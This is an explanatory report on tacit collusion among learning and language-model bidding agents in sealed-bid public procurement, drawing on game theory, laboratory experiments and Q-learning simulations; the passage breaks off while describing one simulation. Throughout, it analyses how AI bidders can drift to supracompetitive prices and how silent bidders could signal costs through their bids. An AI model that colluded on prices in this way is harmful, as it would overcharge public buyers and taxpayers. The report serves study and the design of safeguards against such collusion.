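# Tacit collusion among AI bidding agents in sealed-bid procurement

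## What is sealed-bid procurement, and what is tacit collusion in it?

In sealed-bid procurement, a buyer asks suppliers for secret bids, opens them together, and awards the contract to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. Economists also call this a first-price reverse auction, "reverse" because the bidders are selling and "first-price" because the winner is paid its own bid. Tacit collusion occurs when suppliers keep their bids above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, because each expects its rivals to respond if it undercuts them. Human bidders can in principle do this. Suppliers can now also delegate bidding to software that learns from its own results, or to agents that run on large language models, and these programs might come to bid high together without being instructed to or communicating with each other.

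According to the OECD, government procurement of all kinds came to 12.7% of GDP and 29.9% of government spending in its mostly high-income member countries in 2023. Regional and local bodies did more than 60% of the buying. *Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) puts the average for developed and developing countries alike at about 12% of GDP. *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026) reports that the United States federal government alone committed about $793 billion through contracts in fiscal year 2025. Only part of this money is spent through sealed bids on price alone. That format suits small, uniform contracts for commodities and routine services, while buyers of anything more complicated usually weigh quality as well.

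### One tender, from call to award

A city that needs road salt for the winter first works out how much it wants and what that should cost. It uses this estimate to set a reserve price, the highest price it will accept, which it may publish or keep secret. It then publishes a notice with the specification, the terms and a deadline. Suppliers ask questions, work out their costs and submit sealed bids. At the deadline the city opens all the bids together, ranks them, checks that the lowest bidder meets the requirements and awards the contract. Losing bidders can usually appeal before the award becomes final.

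The Ministério da Economia's *Instrução Normativa SEGES/ME nº 73, de 30 de setembro de 2022* (2022), which sets Brazil's rules for federal purchases at the lowest price, follows nearly the same sequence. Suppliers of goods normally get at least eight working days to prepare, and they may withdraw or replace a bid until the opening. An agency may keep its cost estimate secret until it has judged the bids, provided it gives its reasons. Unlike pure sealed bidding, the Brazilian procedure always includes a phase in which suppliers openly undercut one another.

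*Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) describes the sealed, lowest-price tender as the usual form of procurement for most Western governments, and points to a long theoretical literature in favour of its efficiency. Sealing the bids also helps the buyer because a supplier that cannot see its rivals' bids has to name a price it would accept, and cannot wait and slightly undercut the lowest bid. Rivals cannot respond to an unexpectedly low bid before the contract is awarded.

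After choosing a winner, the buyer may reveal only the winner's name, or the winning bid, or every bid. Sadoune and colleagues trace recent transparency laws to a long history of cartels, and say the published data has helped regulators and researchers find collusion. But a cartel can use the same records to check whether its members bid as they promised, and Chassang and Kawai conclude that collusion is difficult to maintain when losing bids stay hidden. In its checklist for designing tenders, the OECD advises buyers not to reveal bidders' identities to other bidders. Sadoune and colleagues raise the newer concern that a supplier could train a bidding program on the published bids.

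### The competitive benchmark

A high bid may simply reflect a high cost. To judge whether bids are too high, one needs to know what the suppliers would have bid if each had maximised its profit on this tender alone. Game theorists call this competitive benchmark the one-shot Nash equilibrium. *At What Cost?* (2026) defines it formally for procurement. Each supplier has a rule that turns its cost into a bid, and the rules form an equilibrium if no supplier, whatever its cost, could raise its expected profit by bidding differently while the others keep to their rules.

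Even at this benchmark suppliers do not bid their costs, since a supplier that did so would earn nothing when it won. A higher bid brings a larger margin and a smaller chance of winning. Suppose that there are two suppliers, that the cost of each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's, and that the reserve price is 1. Suppose further that the rival always bids halfway between its own cost and 1. Its bids then spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so a bid of 0.7 has a 60% chance of beating them. A supplier with a cost of 0.4 that bids 0.7 earns 0.3 with that chance, or 0.18 on average. If it bids 0.6 it wins 80% of the time but earns only 0.2, which makes 0.16 on average, and a bid of 0.8 also comes out at 0.16. Its best bid is 0.7, halfway between its own cost and 1. The halfway rule is therefore the best answer to itself, and this makes it an equilibrium.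 For n suppliers, each with its own cost c, the rule becomes:

bid = c + (1 − c)/n

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) gives the corresponding result for selling auctions, where each of n buyers bids (n − 1)/n of the item's value to that buyer. Replacing that value with 1 − c, and the buyer's bid with 1 minus the supplier's bid, gives the procurement formula.

The markup over cost, (1 − c)/n, shrinks as suppliers are added. The supplier with the lowest cost wins, and the lowest of n costs averages 1/(n + 1), so the buyer can expect to pay 2/(n + 1). This is 1, the reserve price, with one supplier, 2/3 with two, and 1/2 with three. It is realistic for a tender to have so few suppliers. Nevi's *Declining competition in public procurement* (2026) reports that the number of bidders per tender in Europe is falling and that single-bidder tenders are becoming more common.

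If two suppliers both bid the reserve price whatever their costs, and the buyer picks the winner at random, the buyer pays 1 instead of 2/3, or 50% more. Only half of the extra 1/3 goes to the suppliers as profit. The other half is wasted, because the higher-cost supplier wins the contract half the time, which raises the average cost of doing the work from 1/3 to 1/2. Chassang and Kawai make the same point about real cartels, which often shelter inefficient firms from competition. Each supplier would also be tempted to undercut the other, since a bid of 0.99 would win the contract for certain, while a bid of 1 wins it half the time.

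The competitive benchmark depends on the assumptions, and simulations of AI bidders often use simpler ones than these. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Tai, 2026), two suppliers both have a cost of zero and choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. Tai takes the lowest price above cost, 1/6, as the competitive bid. Sadoune and colleagues let suppliers choose only between a fair price and a collusive one, and assume that everyone knows everyone's position because public tender data reveal so much. A bid of 2/3 would be four times the benchmark in Tai's model but an ordinary competitive bid in the example above, so a percentage above the benchmark means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used. Real buyers have less information than these researchers, because they see the bids but not the costs.

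### Agreement, silent understanding, or neither

Explicit collusion is coordination through an agreement or communication between suppliers. In tenders it goes by the name of bid rigging, and the conspirators usually settle in advance who will win. The OECD (2025), in its *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement*, distinguishes four forms, which cartels often combine:

- In cover bidding, the designated losers submit bids that are too high, or that carry terms the buyer cannot accept, so that the tender looks competitive.
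- In bid suppression, some suppliers agree not to bid or to withdraw their bids.
- In bid rotation, the suppliers keep bidding but take turns to win.
- In market allocation, they divide customers, regions or types of contract among themselves and stay out of one another's share.

According to OECD guidelines, conspirators commonly maintain an agreement by monitoring one another, establishing a way to punish those who deviate, and compensating the losing bidders, for instance with subcontracts. The guidelines also list market conditions that favour bid rigging, including few suppliers with similar costs, little entry, simple products, a steady flow of similar tenders and a strong focus on price. These conditions depend little on communication between suppliers. A supplier that bids against the same two rivals every month, and sees their bids, can work out for itself what a price war would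 cost.

Suppose two salt suppliers both bid the reserve price year after year. If they agreed to do so over the telephone, that is bid rigging. But they may be colluding tacitly, without ever having spoken. Each keeps bidding the reserve price because the last time one of them went lower, the other answered with very low bids for several tenders and both lost money. Economists call this expected response enforcement, and it makes undercutting unprofitable. Without it, a supplier that cared about its profit would bid just below the reserve price and win the contract.

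High bids can also occur without an agreement or a threat. Both suppliers may have high costs that year. Or each may use a program that settled on the reserve price early, never properly tried lower bids, and would keep bidding the reserve price even if its rival undercut it. In that case the bids are supracompetitive, meaning above the benchmark, but only because the programs bid poorly. Chassang and Kawai point out that suppliers may also take turns winning under ordinary competition, because a firm with a full order book has higher costs and bids higher until it has worked off the backlog.

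The bids in a single tender can be identical in all of these cases. The cases differ in what led to the bids and in what would happen after a price cut. This difference matters legally because United States law penalises conspiracies but not tacit collusion. It also matters to a buyer, since hiding the losing bids may weaken a tacit understanding but will have little effect on a program that does not react to its rivals.

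Writers on algorithms do not always distinguish these cases. Tai deliberately uses "collusion" more broadly than American antitrust law does, to include tacit behaviour, and Sadoune and colleagues write of "accidental algorithmic collusion", which arises solely from the pursuit of profit. High prices at the end of a simulation are therefore not enough to establish whether the programs punish undercutting or have merely failed to learn to compete.

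### What suppliers use AI for

In this report, an AI supplier agent is a program that takes in the details of a tender and chooses the bid without a person deciding each price. It may be a learning bidder, which adjusts its bids by trial and error based on the profits they bring, or a language-model bidder, which runs on a large language model and takes its instructions in words. Much of the AI that suppliers are known to use helps write the tender documents rather than choose the bid.

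The evidence on AI use in bid writing comes mainly from companies that sell the tools and so have an interest in showing strong demand. Loopio, which makes proposal software, found that 79% of the teams it surveyed had used generative AI to write proposals, while in 2023 only 34% had made it part of their daily work. They used it mainly to draft, edit, summarise and check the quality of text. AutogenAI, another vendor, commissioned a survey of 511 people involved in bid writing, of whom 92% wanted AI tools and about a third had them. The two surveys differ partly because trying a chatbot on a draft is a lower bar than having a tool from one's employer. Neither company lists pricing among the uses.

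Software that sends prices is older, and the documented cases come from open electronic auctions. *Uso de robôs nos pregões eletrônicos* (Jezini Netto, 2015), a presentation for Brazil's federal audit court, reproduces the log of an auction in which one supplier used a robot. The robot responded to 17 rival bids, most of them within about a second, undercutting each by less than ten reais on a price of more than 1.6 million. It held the lowest bid for 96% of the closing phase, and the supplier won. In 2013, the Brazilian government tried to slow such robots by requiring at least 20 seconds between two bids from the same supplier. By 2022, it had made automatic bidding available to all suppliers. Under the Ministério da Economia's rules, a supplier can enter a secret minimum price, and the government's platform then automatically sends the supplier's bids down to that minimum.

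Russian suppliers have used similar robots to carry out cartel agreements. *The Federal Antimonopoly Service is following a digital trail* (2018), a law firm's account, describes the auction robot as an optional module on the bidding platform, lawful in itself, that bids until the price reaches a threshold set by the user. In a case from the Murmansk region, two waste companies with an oral agreement took part in 25 electronic auctions. They drove the price down by more than half when outsiders joined in, but when they were alone, each bid only once, at 0.5% and 1% below the starting price. The Russian competition authority, the FAS, later reported a suspected cartel of two medical suppliers that had programmed their robots in much the same way across 49 auctions worth about 100 million roubles.

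These robots followed fixed instructions. In the Russian cases, people had allegedly or demonstrably agreed on the scheme beforehand, which makes it explicit collusion carried out with software. The robots' main advantage, replying quickly to a visible bid, is also of no use in a sealed tender. The programs in the simulations instead choose the price level themselves and revise it from one tender to the next. No public source documents a supplier letting a learning bidder or a language-model bidder set its prices in sealed public tenders.

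This is weak evidence that none does. Firms keep their pricing methods private. Tai, who studies a basic learning method, supposes that the algorithms in use are much more advanced but concedes that little is publicly known about them. Automated pricing is common where prices are public. Tai cites a finding that a third of Amazon sellers had adopted it by 2015. In a sealed tender, the buyer receives one number from each supplier, so there is no series of split-second replies to suggest that a bidder is a machine. Jezini Netto had a log of such replies and still ended the presentation on the difficulty of proving that a bidder was not human.

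## Can bidders who never talk keep bids high?

In theory they can, if the same few suppliers often bid against each other and can see the results of past tenders. In laboratory auctions, people who could not talk have mostly failed to keep bids high. Economists study silent coordination as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same decision many times and can base each choice on what the others did before.

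### How patient must suppliers be?

Suppose n suppliers all have a cost of zero, the reserve price is 1, and the buyer holds one tender per period with no known last one. If several suppliers tie for the lowest bid, the buyer draws lots. Every supplier bids 1 as long as the others have done so. Once somebody wins with a lower bid, they all bid zero in every later tender, and nobody earns anything again. The threat is believable because a supplier whose rivals bid zero cannot make a profit whatever it bids.

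Whether it deters anyone depends on how much the suppliers care about later tenders. The discount factor, d, measures this: it is what a profit of 1 in the next tender is worth today. A supplier that keeps bidding 1 expects 1/n from this tender, d/n from the next, d²/n from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 1/(n(1 − d)). A supplier that undercuts by a hair takes the whole contract, worth almost 1, and earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting does not pay if the first amount is at least 1, which means

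d ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep bids high without talking, two suppliers need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need about 0.67 and ten need 0.9. The threshold rises because each additional supplier shrinks everyone's share, while the gain from undercutting stays the same.

The same threshold appears in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, a model of repeated price competition among firms that differ in patience, but there the average discount factor must exceed (n − 1)/n. A firm with a discount factor of 0.3 will keep colluding only if it gets at least 70% of the work, but a rival at 0.8 needs only 20%, so some divisions satisfy both. The firms in this model agree on a division by communicating. Silent bidders in a tender have only the buyer's lottery, which gives them half each, so the impatient one would undercut.

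Suppliers could also take turns. One bids 1, the others bid higher or stay out, and the next tender belongs to someone else. The supplier most tempted to cheat is the one that has just won, because n − 1 more tenders will pass before its turn comes round again. Its future turns are worth d^(n−1)/(1 − d^n), and this must be at least 1, so rotation holds if

d^(n−1) + d^n ≥ 1

Suppliers who take turns winning can keep bids high only if their discount factor, the weight they give to profit from the next contract relative to this one, is at least about 0.62 with two suppliers or 0.75 with three. Rotation earns each supplier the same average income as equal sharing but requires more patience, because the most recent winner has to wait for its next turn.

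### Rare tenders, large contracts and newcomers

Interest rates alone rarely make suppliers too impatient to keep bids high. At 10% a year, the discount factor is 0.99 between monthly tenders and 0.91 between yearly ones. If the buyer holds a tender only every five years, the factor falls to 0.62, which is barely high enough for two suppliers to take turns winning and too low for three to keep bids high at all.

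The risk that the tenders will stop matters more. If a yearly tender has a 30% chance each year of never coming back, because the buyer changes its plans or leaves the market, the discount factor drops from 0.91 to 0.64. High bids are even harder to sustain when bidders know which tender will be the last. No bidder has a reason to hold back in that one, so no bidder can lose anything by undercutting in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier tender.

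Contracts also differ in size. If today's contract is worth k times the usual one, equal sharing survives only if k is at most d/((n − 1)(1 − d)). With a discount factor d of 0.9, two suppliers can keep sharing even when a contract is nine times the usual size, but five suppliers cannot when it is two and a half times the usual size.

High bids attract newcomers. A newcomer that joins the understanding raises the number of suppliers, n, and at a discount factor of 0.9 at most ten suppliers can share and at most seven can rotate. A newcomer that bids competitively takes work from the others until they drive it out or give up. Chassang and Kawai describe price wars as the threat that keeps both cartel members and potential entrants from undercutting. As evidence, they report that after some Japanese towns introduced a minimum price for municipal tenders, winning bids fell and more firms took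 part in the tenders that were probably cartelised.

The simple model shows why a floor can lower prices. If bids cannot go below m, a price war still leaves each supplier with m/n per tender, so it hurts less. The patience needed for equal sharing therefore rises to (n − 1)/(n − m). For two suppliers, a floor at half the reserve price raises it from 0.5 to 0.67. The Japanese cartels presumably talked, but the threat of a price war works the same way for suppliers that do not.

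### When suppliers do not know each other's costs

So far, all suppliers have had the same known cost. When costs are private and change from tender to tender, suppliers still want high bids, but they also want the supplier with the lowest cost to do the work. To arrange that, they have to find out which supplier it is.

Most of the theory on this problem is about selling auctions. The substitution that gave the procurement formula for the competitive benchmark works here too, so the results also apply to procurement if their other assumptions hold there.

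*Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares two kinds of cartel. Members of a strong cartel can pay one another and keep newcomers out, so in effect they hold their own auction for the right to win. Members of a weak cartel cannot make payments, and the best they can do is submit identical bids. If they instead tried to give the contract to whoever reported the lowest cost, every member would report a very low cost. Identical bids avoid this problem because they do not depend on members' costs.

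In the earlier example of two suppliers whose costs fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a reserve price of 1, competition leaves the suppliers a joint profit of 1/3 per tender. If they both bid the reserve price, they earn 1/2. A strong cartel, which always has its lowest-cost member win at the reserve price, earns 2/3. Identical bidding earns 75% of the strong cartel's profit, and competition earns 50%.

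Identical bidding captures a smaller share of the full profit as the number of suppliers grows, because a lottery among more firms is less likely to pick the cheapest. The share is 67% with three suppliers and 55% with ten. Competition yields far less, only 1/n of the full profit with n suppliers.

Suppliers can all bid the reserve price without talking. But they must be more patient to keep doing so when costs are private, because a supplier whose cost happens to be zero today has a strong incentive to undercut the others and win the contract for certain. If undercutting permanently returns the suppliers to ordinary competition, they can sustain identical bids only when d is at least (2n + 2)/(2n + 3). The table compares this threshold with those for suppliers with zero cost.

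| Suppliers | Equal sharing, zero cost | Rotation, zero cost | Identical bids, private costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The last column starts high because a return to competition is a mild punishment for two suppliers, who would still make decent margins. It then rises slowly because the punishment gets harsher as the number of suppliers grows to ten. At 10% interest, up to four suppliers could sustain identical bids in a yearly tender, but not even two could if the tender were held every two years. A fiercer price war would lower these thresholds, if the suppliers were willing to fight it.

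Suppliers that meet repeatedly can also compensate each other with future contracts instead of money. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) analyzes this for firms whose prices are public and whose costs change at random each period. In the most profitable schemes, a firm with a high cost gives up sales today and receives a larger expected share of the market later. If costs can take only a limited number of values and the firms are patient enough, they can earn the full cartel profit.

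This depends on treating firms differently according to their past. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, studied schemes in which all firms bear every punishment equally, so no firm can gain future share at another's expense. Giving today's sale to a low-cost firm then requires some other way to stop the rest from posing as low-cost firms, such as a price war. Because a price war hurts every firm, a single rigid price becomes attractive. In other work by Athey and Bagwell, cost differences persist, and the best scheme is again a single price with equal shares.

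In practice, costs can take any value, and results for a few cost levels do not always extend to that case. Aoyagi (2003), in *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions*, built a scheme for two bidders whose costs can take any value. In procurement terms, the suppliers report their costs to a coordinator before each tender. The one that reports the lower cost bids the reserve price, and the other stays out. The winner may then enter a period of several tenders in which its rival has priority, and a lower reported cost makes this more likely. A supplier that understates its cost to win one contract is therefore more likely to lose the next few. When the period ends, the suppliers return to the original arrangement.

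With evenly spread costs, the scheme earns 88.6% of the full cartel profit, compared with 75% for identical bids. The rest is lost during the priority spells, when the higher-cost supplier often does the work. The scheme is an equilibrium in this example if the discount factor is at least 0.95, which requires considerably more patience from suppliers than identical bidding does.

A tighter reserve price reduces what suppliers can gain by colluding. Aoyagi's figures, translated into procurement, show that with a reserve price in the middle of the cost range, competition already yields 80% of the full cartel profit and identical bids yield 90%. The full cartel profit is also less than a third of what it was under the looser reserve price. The drawback for the buyer is that a quarter of tenders fail because neither supplier can do the work at that price.

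### Replacing talk with bids

In the main part of Aoyagi's paper, the bidders use a coordinator, as an ordinary cartel would. Aoyagi then removes all communication before the tender and shows that two bidders can still get arbitrarily close to the same profit, provided that the buyer announces the winner and the winning bid. They convey their costs through tiny differences in their bids.

In the example, where costs are evenly spread, a supplier with cost c would bid 1 − (1 − c)/2 under competition. In the silent scheme, the suppliers shrink the gap between their bids and the reserve price to a small fraction of its competitive size, say a fiftieth, and bid 1 − (1 − c)/100. A supplier with a cost of zero bids 0.99 and one with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.994. The lower-cost supplier still wins and the buyer still pays almost the full reserve price, but the winning bid now reveals the winner's cost.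 The suppliers use that cost to set the probability of a priority spell, and they need a random event that both can see to decide whether the spell begins.

Aoyagi credits Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn with a related proof that silent bidders in a first-price auction without a reserve price can do strictly better than under any scheme that ignores the past. Silent bidders in this setting still cannot take the full surplus, but the shortfall shrinks as the ring grows. Large rings would thus have more to gain than small ones from a clever silent scheme, though they need more patience to sustain any scheme.

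These proofs show that a plan would be stable once everyone followed it, but they don't explain how suppliers that have never spoken would all come to follow the same plan, with the same factor of a fiftieth and the same length of spell. Bidding the reserve price is an obvious plan that needs no such details. Taking turns is nearly as obvious, and two suppliers could start without communicating. Both would bid the reserve price, the buyer's lottery would pick one, and that supplier would let the other win the next tender.

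*Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* (2008) tries to capture this difficulty by allowing only strategies that bidders could arrive at without communicating. If their strategies cannot refer to particular rivals, collusion is impossible. If they can, not communicating still limits what impatient bidders achieve, but sufficiently patient bidders can gain about as much as they would without that limit.

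### What suppliers need to see

A supplier can respond to undercutting only if it finds out about it. The silent schemes require different information, so which of them are possible depends on how much the buyer reveals.

If the buyer announces only the winner's name, equal sharing is hard to enforce. A supplier that always bids slightly below the reserve price wins every time, and to its rival this looks like bad luck. Even when both suppliers keep to the arrangement, there is a one in sixteen chance that the same firm wins five tenders in a row, counting from any given tender. The rival has to start a price war on suspicion and will sometimes punish an innocent firm. Under rotation, the winner's name is enough to prove cheating, because it shows that a firm has won out of turn. If the buyer also publishes the winning bid, an undercut is immediately visible under equal sharing too.

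In these simple schemes, a bidder that cheats wins, so the others don't need to see the losing bids to detect cheating. Losing bids become useful when a cheater can lose, as when the intended winner bids below the reserve price and keeps its exact bid secret. A rival may then try to undercut it and fail. If the losing bids were hidden, that rival would escape punishment.

Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Mediated Collusion*, analysed first-price auctions in which firms know one another's costs and an intermediary recommends bids and penalises firms that disobey. The more the buyer discloses about the bids, the higher the cartel's maximum profit. If the buyer discloses only the winner, or only the winner and the winning bid, an intermediary does not help the cartel. The model covers explicit collusion, but a supplier colluding tacitly has the same interest in detecting failed attempts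 to undercut, and it has no intermediary to ask.

### What people manage in the laboratory

Experiments can separate bidders who talk from bidders who don't, which is almost impossible with real tenders. Up to the mid-1990s, experimenters had not reported outright collusion without communication in standard auction experiments. Isaac and Walker (1985) let bidders talk in *Information and conspiracy in sealed bid auctions*. Agranov and Yariv (2017) report in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* that the participants in that study met face to face between repeated first-price auctions with private values, but could not discuss those values or pay each other. Later researchers cite the 1985 study as evidence that conspiracies in sealed bidding can be quite effective when bidders are allowed to talk.

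Agranov and Yariv ran larger experiments with 388 people at the University of California, Irvine. In each auction, two bidders competed for an item worth between 0 and 100 cents to each of them, with all values equally likely. One group bid in silence. A second could exchange instant messages before bidding, and a third could also send money to the other bidder after seeing the result. Most sessions had ten rounds with a new random partner each time, and the analysis uses the later rounds, after people had learned the task.

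The researchers also had some bidders play repeatedly with the same partner, for comparison. After every round, the game had a 10% chance of ending, which works like a discount factor of 0.9. Twelve pairs played the repeated first-price auction in silence and thirteen could send messages. The table gives the average selling price and the price a buyer would pay in the equivalent tender with costs between 0 and 100 and a reserve price of 100.

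| First-price auctions | Average selling price | Equivalent tender price |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| New partners, silent | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| New partners, messages | 36.5 | 63.5 |
| New partners, messages and payments | 8.7 | 91.3 |
| Same partner, silent | 51.7 | 48.3 |
| Same partner, messages | 32.5 | 67.5 |

The silent pairs that met repeatedly competed just as hard as strangers did, although they had a good opportunity to collude. Two bidders with evenly spread values need a discount factor of 0.86 to sustain identical bids at the minimum, and the experiment used 0.9. Agranov and Yariv point out that the repeated game has an equilibrium with a price of zero. The pairs nevertheless bid much more aggressively than the single-auction benchmark, as people in such experiments usually do.

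Twelve pairs from one session are a small sample, and each pair played the repeated game only once. People who had been through a few price wars might have learned to avoid them. Still, keeping bids high without talking is in theory easiest with two bidders, so a failure here suggests that silent groups of three or five would struggle too.

Among strangers, messages moved bids most of the way back to the benchmark. In most of these auctions, nobody mentioned values, bids or strategy. Among fixed partners with messages, the average price was also close to the benchmark, but the item sold for practically nothing in 45% of the auctions, while in others the bidders competed. The pairs that achieved these low prices tended to take turns winning regardless of who valued the item more, which is bid rotation. The bidder with the higher value won 77% of the time, compared with 89% among silent strangers.

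Payments mattered most. When bidders could exchange messages and payments, 71% of first-price auctions ended at a price of practically zero, compared with fewer than 2% without communication, even though the partners were strangers and nobody could enforce a promise to pay. Most people told each other their values, usually truthfully, and let the bidder with the higher value win at a low price. When the price was minimal, the winner sent the loser money in 85% of cases, and the most common gift was exactly half the gain. A bidder who lets a rival win wants something in return, and suppliers who do not communicate can provide it only by letting that rival win a later auction.

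Prices can respond to published bids without any collusion. Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2002) studied disclosure in the laboratory in *Information disclosure in auctions*. Ockenfels and Selten found that first-price selling auctions raise less revenue when bidders learn the losing bids. They attributed this to bidders judging their last bid with hindsight and comparing themselves with others. A winner who sees that the next bid was far lower realises that a lower bid would have won too, and bids less next time. In procurement, a winning supplier sees how much more it could have charged and bids higher next time. This increase involves no threat of retaliation and would not count as tacit collusion.

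Cason, Kannan and Siebert (2010), in *An Experimental Study of Information Revelation Policies in Sequential Auctions*, used procurement auctions with private costs, which are closer to real tenders. They compared publishing all the bids between auctions with publishing only the winning one. Each supplier wants to learn about its rival's costs while hiding its own, and a low bid may reveal that its costs are low. Suppliers behaved largely as the theory of this trade-off predicts. The trade-off gives them another reason to change their bids when the buyer reveals more, again without any understanding between them. A rise in average bids under fuller disclosure is therefore not enough to show that suppliers have begun to collude.

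### Which of these conditions do real tenders meet?

Public buyers often publish the bid records that suppliers need to coordinate without talking. There are often few bidders, and suppliers that bid against each other every few weeks have discount factors well above every threshold in the table.

Real contracts are less regular than those in the models. Chassang and Kawai classify fewer than 5% of the auctions in their Japanese public-works data as recurring, most of them for repair and maintenance. The same construction firms may bid against each other constantly, but the jobs differ in size and location, so one turn at winning is not worth the same as another. Contracts for road salt or school milk are much closer to those in the models. A secret reserve price also makes tacit collusion harder, because suppliers that do not know the highest acceptable bid cannot all settle on it at the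 first attempt without communicating.

Quality scoring also makes an understanding between bidders harder to maintain. When Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism began to score proposals as well as prices, bidders could no longer be sure that the intended winner would win. Prices fell. Chassang and Kawai argue that the change should have raised prices under competition, and they attribute the fall to weaker cartel discipline.

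Most of the theory also assumes that the buyer never reacts to the bids. Aoyagi calls this the model's most severe restriction. Larionov (2023) drops the assumption for selling auctions in which each bidder's value is either high or low, and finds an equilibrium in which a patient seller captures the entire gain from trade by adjusting the reserve price, even though all bids are public. A city that resets its reserve price after a run of suspiciously high bids makes tacit collusion less profitable, though fixed rules may prevent a public body from doing this.

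A regular, transparent tender for a simple product with two or three established suppliers meets nearly all the formal conditions for tacit collusion. But it doesn't give the bidders a shared plan, and the silent pairs in the laboratory failed for lack of one, even though they had enough patience and information. Learning algorithms could avoid this problem by gradually reaching high bids through trial and error, without working out a plan.

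## What do learning algorithms do in repeated sealed-bid auctions?

In some simulations, learning algorithms settle on high bids through trial and error alone, but in many others they bid competitively. High bids appear mostly when two identical programs with unchanging costs face each other for tens of thousands of rounds or more. Few suppliers will bid on that many tenders.

### How a Q-learning bidder chooses its bid

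Q-learning is the method that researchers have studied most. A Q-learning bidder keeps a number for every bid it can make. The number estimates the profit from this tender and all later ones if the program makes that bid now. In most tenders the program makes the bid with the highest estimate. Now and then it makes a random bid instead, which researchers call exploration, because otherwise it might never find out what other bids earn. After the tender, it revises the estimate for the bid it made:

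new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + d × highest estimate)

The learning rate, a, sets how much a single result changes the estimate, and d is the discount factor from the theory of repeated games.

Take a supplier with a cost of zero, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Its highest estimate is 6, for a bid of 4/6. If it and its rival both bid 4/6, they split the contract and the supplier earns 1/3. Its new estimate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (0.333 + 0.95 × 6), or 6.003. If the rival had undercut it, its profit would have been zero and the new estimate 5.97, a drop of only 0.03. If its second-best bid has an estimate of 5.8, the supplier switches only after losing seven tenders in a row, unless a random bid intervenes.

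The program leaves the estimates for all its other bids unchanged, even if a change in the rival's behaviour has since made them wrong. The simplest version also uses the same set of estimates whatever happened in the last tender. A more elaborate one keeps a separate set for each possible outcome of that tender, so it can bid differently after a rival has undercut it. Tai notes that Q-learning was proved in 1992 to find the best choices for a single decision-maker in a stable environment. The proof does not cover two programs that keep changing each other's profits.

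### How two simple programs end up far from the competitive price

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated a selling auction, with online advertising in mind, in which two Q-learning programs competed repeatedly for the same item. The item was worth 1 to each program, and each chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each program learned whether it had won but kept no record of earlier auctions. Across 1,000 runs of 1,000,000 auctions each, first-price auctions ended with an average price of 0.24, compared with a competitive benchmark of 0.95. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the same programs reached 0.95.

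The rest of this experiment is easier to follow in procurement terms, and the translation is exact. Subtracting every bid from 1 turns the two buyers into two suppliers with zero costs, bidding under a reserve price of 1. A winning buyer's profit, 1 minus its bid, becomes the winning supplier's bid, so the programs would make the same calculations. The city would pay 0.76 on average, compared with a benchmark of 0.05.

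Suppose that both suppliers bid 0.70 and share the work. One of them tries 0.65, wins every tender and keeps bidding 0.65. The other keeps losing until its estimate of what 0.70 earns falls far enough that it tries another bid. If it also chooses 0.65, the two share the work again, but at a lower price. Each then finds that 0.65 earns less than 0.70 used to. Because their estimates for 0.70 still partly reflect when they shared the work at that price, both suppliers' bids drift back up.

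In a first-price auction, a winner can also gain by raising its bid. A supplier that bids 0.40 against a rival's 0.70 would still win at 0.65 and earn more. Winners therefore raise their bids to one step below the rival's, and when the two next bid the same amount, that amount tends to be high. In a second-price auction, the winner is paid the rival's bid regardless of its own, so it has no reason to raise its bid, and prices fall to the lowest level.

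Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the gap between the two formats. Second-price bidders went back to competing even when they started at high prices, which suggests that the gap doesn't depend on their never coming across such prices. Restricting bidders' experiments to neighbouring bids, where a profitable undercut is easy to find, made little difference in first-price auctions, so trouble finding one probably doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers built an artificial pull towards collusive bids into the exploration rule, second-price bidders stopped competing fully too. This supports the drift as the main cause.

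The programs might also have stopped experimenting too early. Their settings imply that each made only about 125 random bids in a million auctions, although high starting estimates made them try every bid at first. A test of 100 million auctions kept one bid in 1,000 random throughout. The programs never settled, but they spent most of their time moving among several prices far from the benchmark.

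Prices stop short of the reserve price because a bid near it almost never wins while both programs are still bidding more or less at random, so the programs' estimate of that bid's value falls sharply early on. When the researchers added bids that amounted to staying out of the auction, the programs settled more often on the most profitable price. Adding a third bidder made high prices harder to sustain at a discount factor of 0.99, but high prices returned at 0.999. Against an outsider who bid at random between 0 and 1, the two suppliers mostly bid 0.35 or 0.40, although 0.50 would have earned them more.

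Giving bidders more information after each auction had a much larger effect. In 500 further runs, the programs also learned the lowest bid that would have won. In procurement, this corresponds to telling each supplier the highest bid that would have won. A program with this information can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. If the rival is at 0.65, the program records that 0.70 would have earned nothing. This corrects the out-of-date estimate that led both suppliers to raise their bids again. Prices fell to about 0.10. Google began giving advertisers this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to the first-price format.

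The effect of disclosure depends on how the program uses the information. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that can remember recent bids might use the same information to coordinate.

### A simulation of procurement, and its benchmark

Tai gave the programs that kind of memory. Each of the two zero-cost suppliers sees both bids from the previous tender before it chooses again among the seven possible prices, which are 1/6 apart. There are 49 possible pairs of previous bids and seven possible new ones, so each program has 343 estimates to learn. It starts by bidding at random and explores less and less over 100,000 tenders. This yields about 20,000 random bids, or 58 per estimate. (Tai gives 408, which divides by the 49 pairs alone.)

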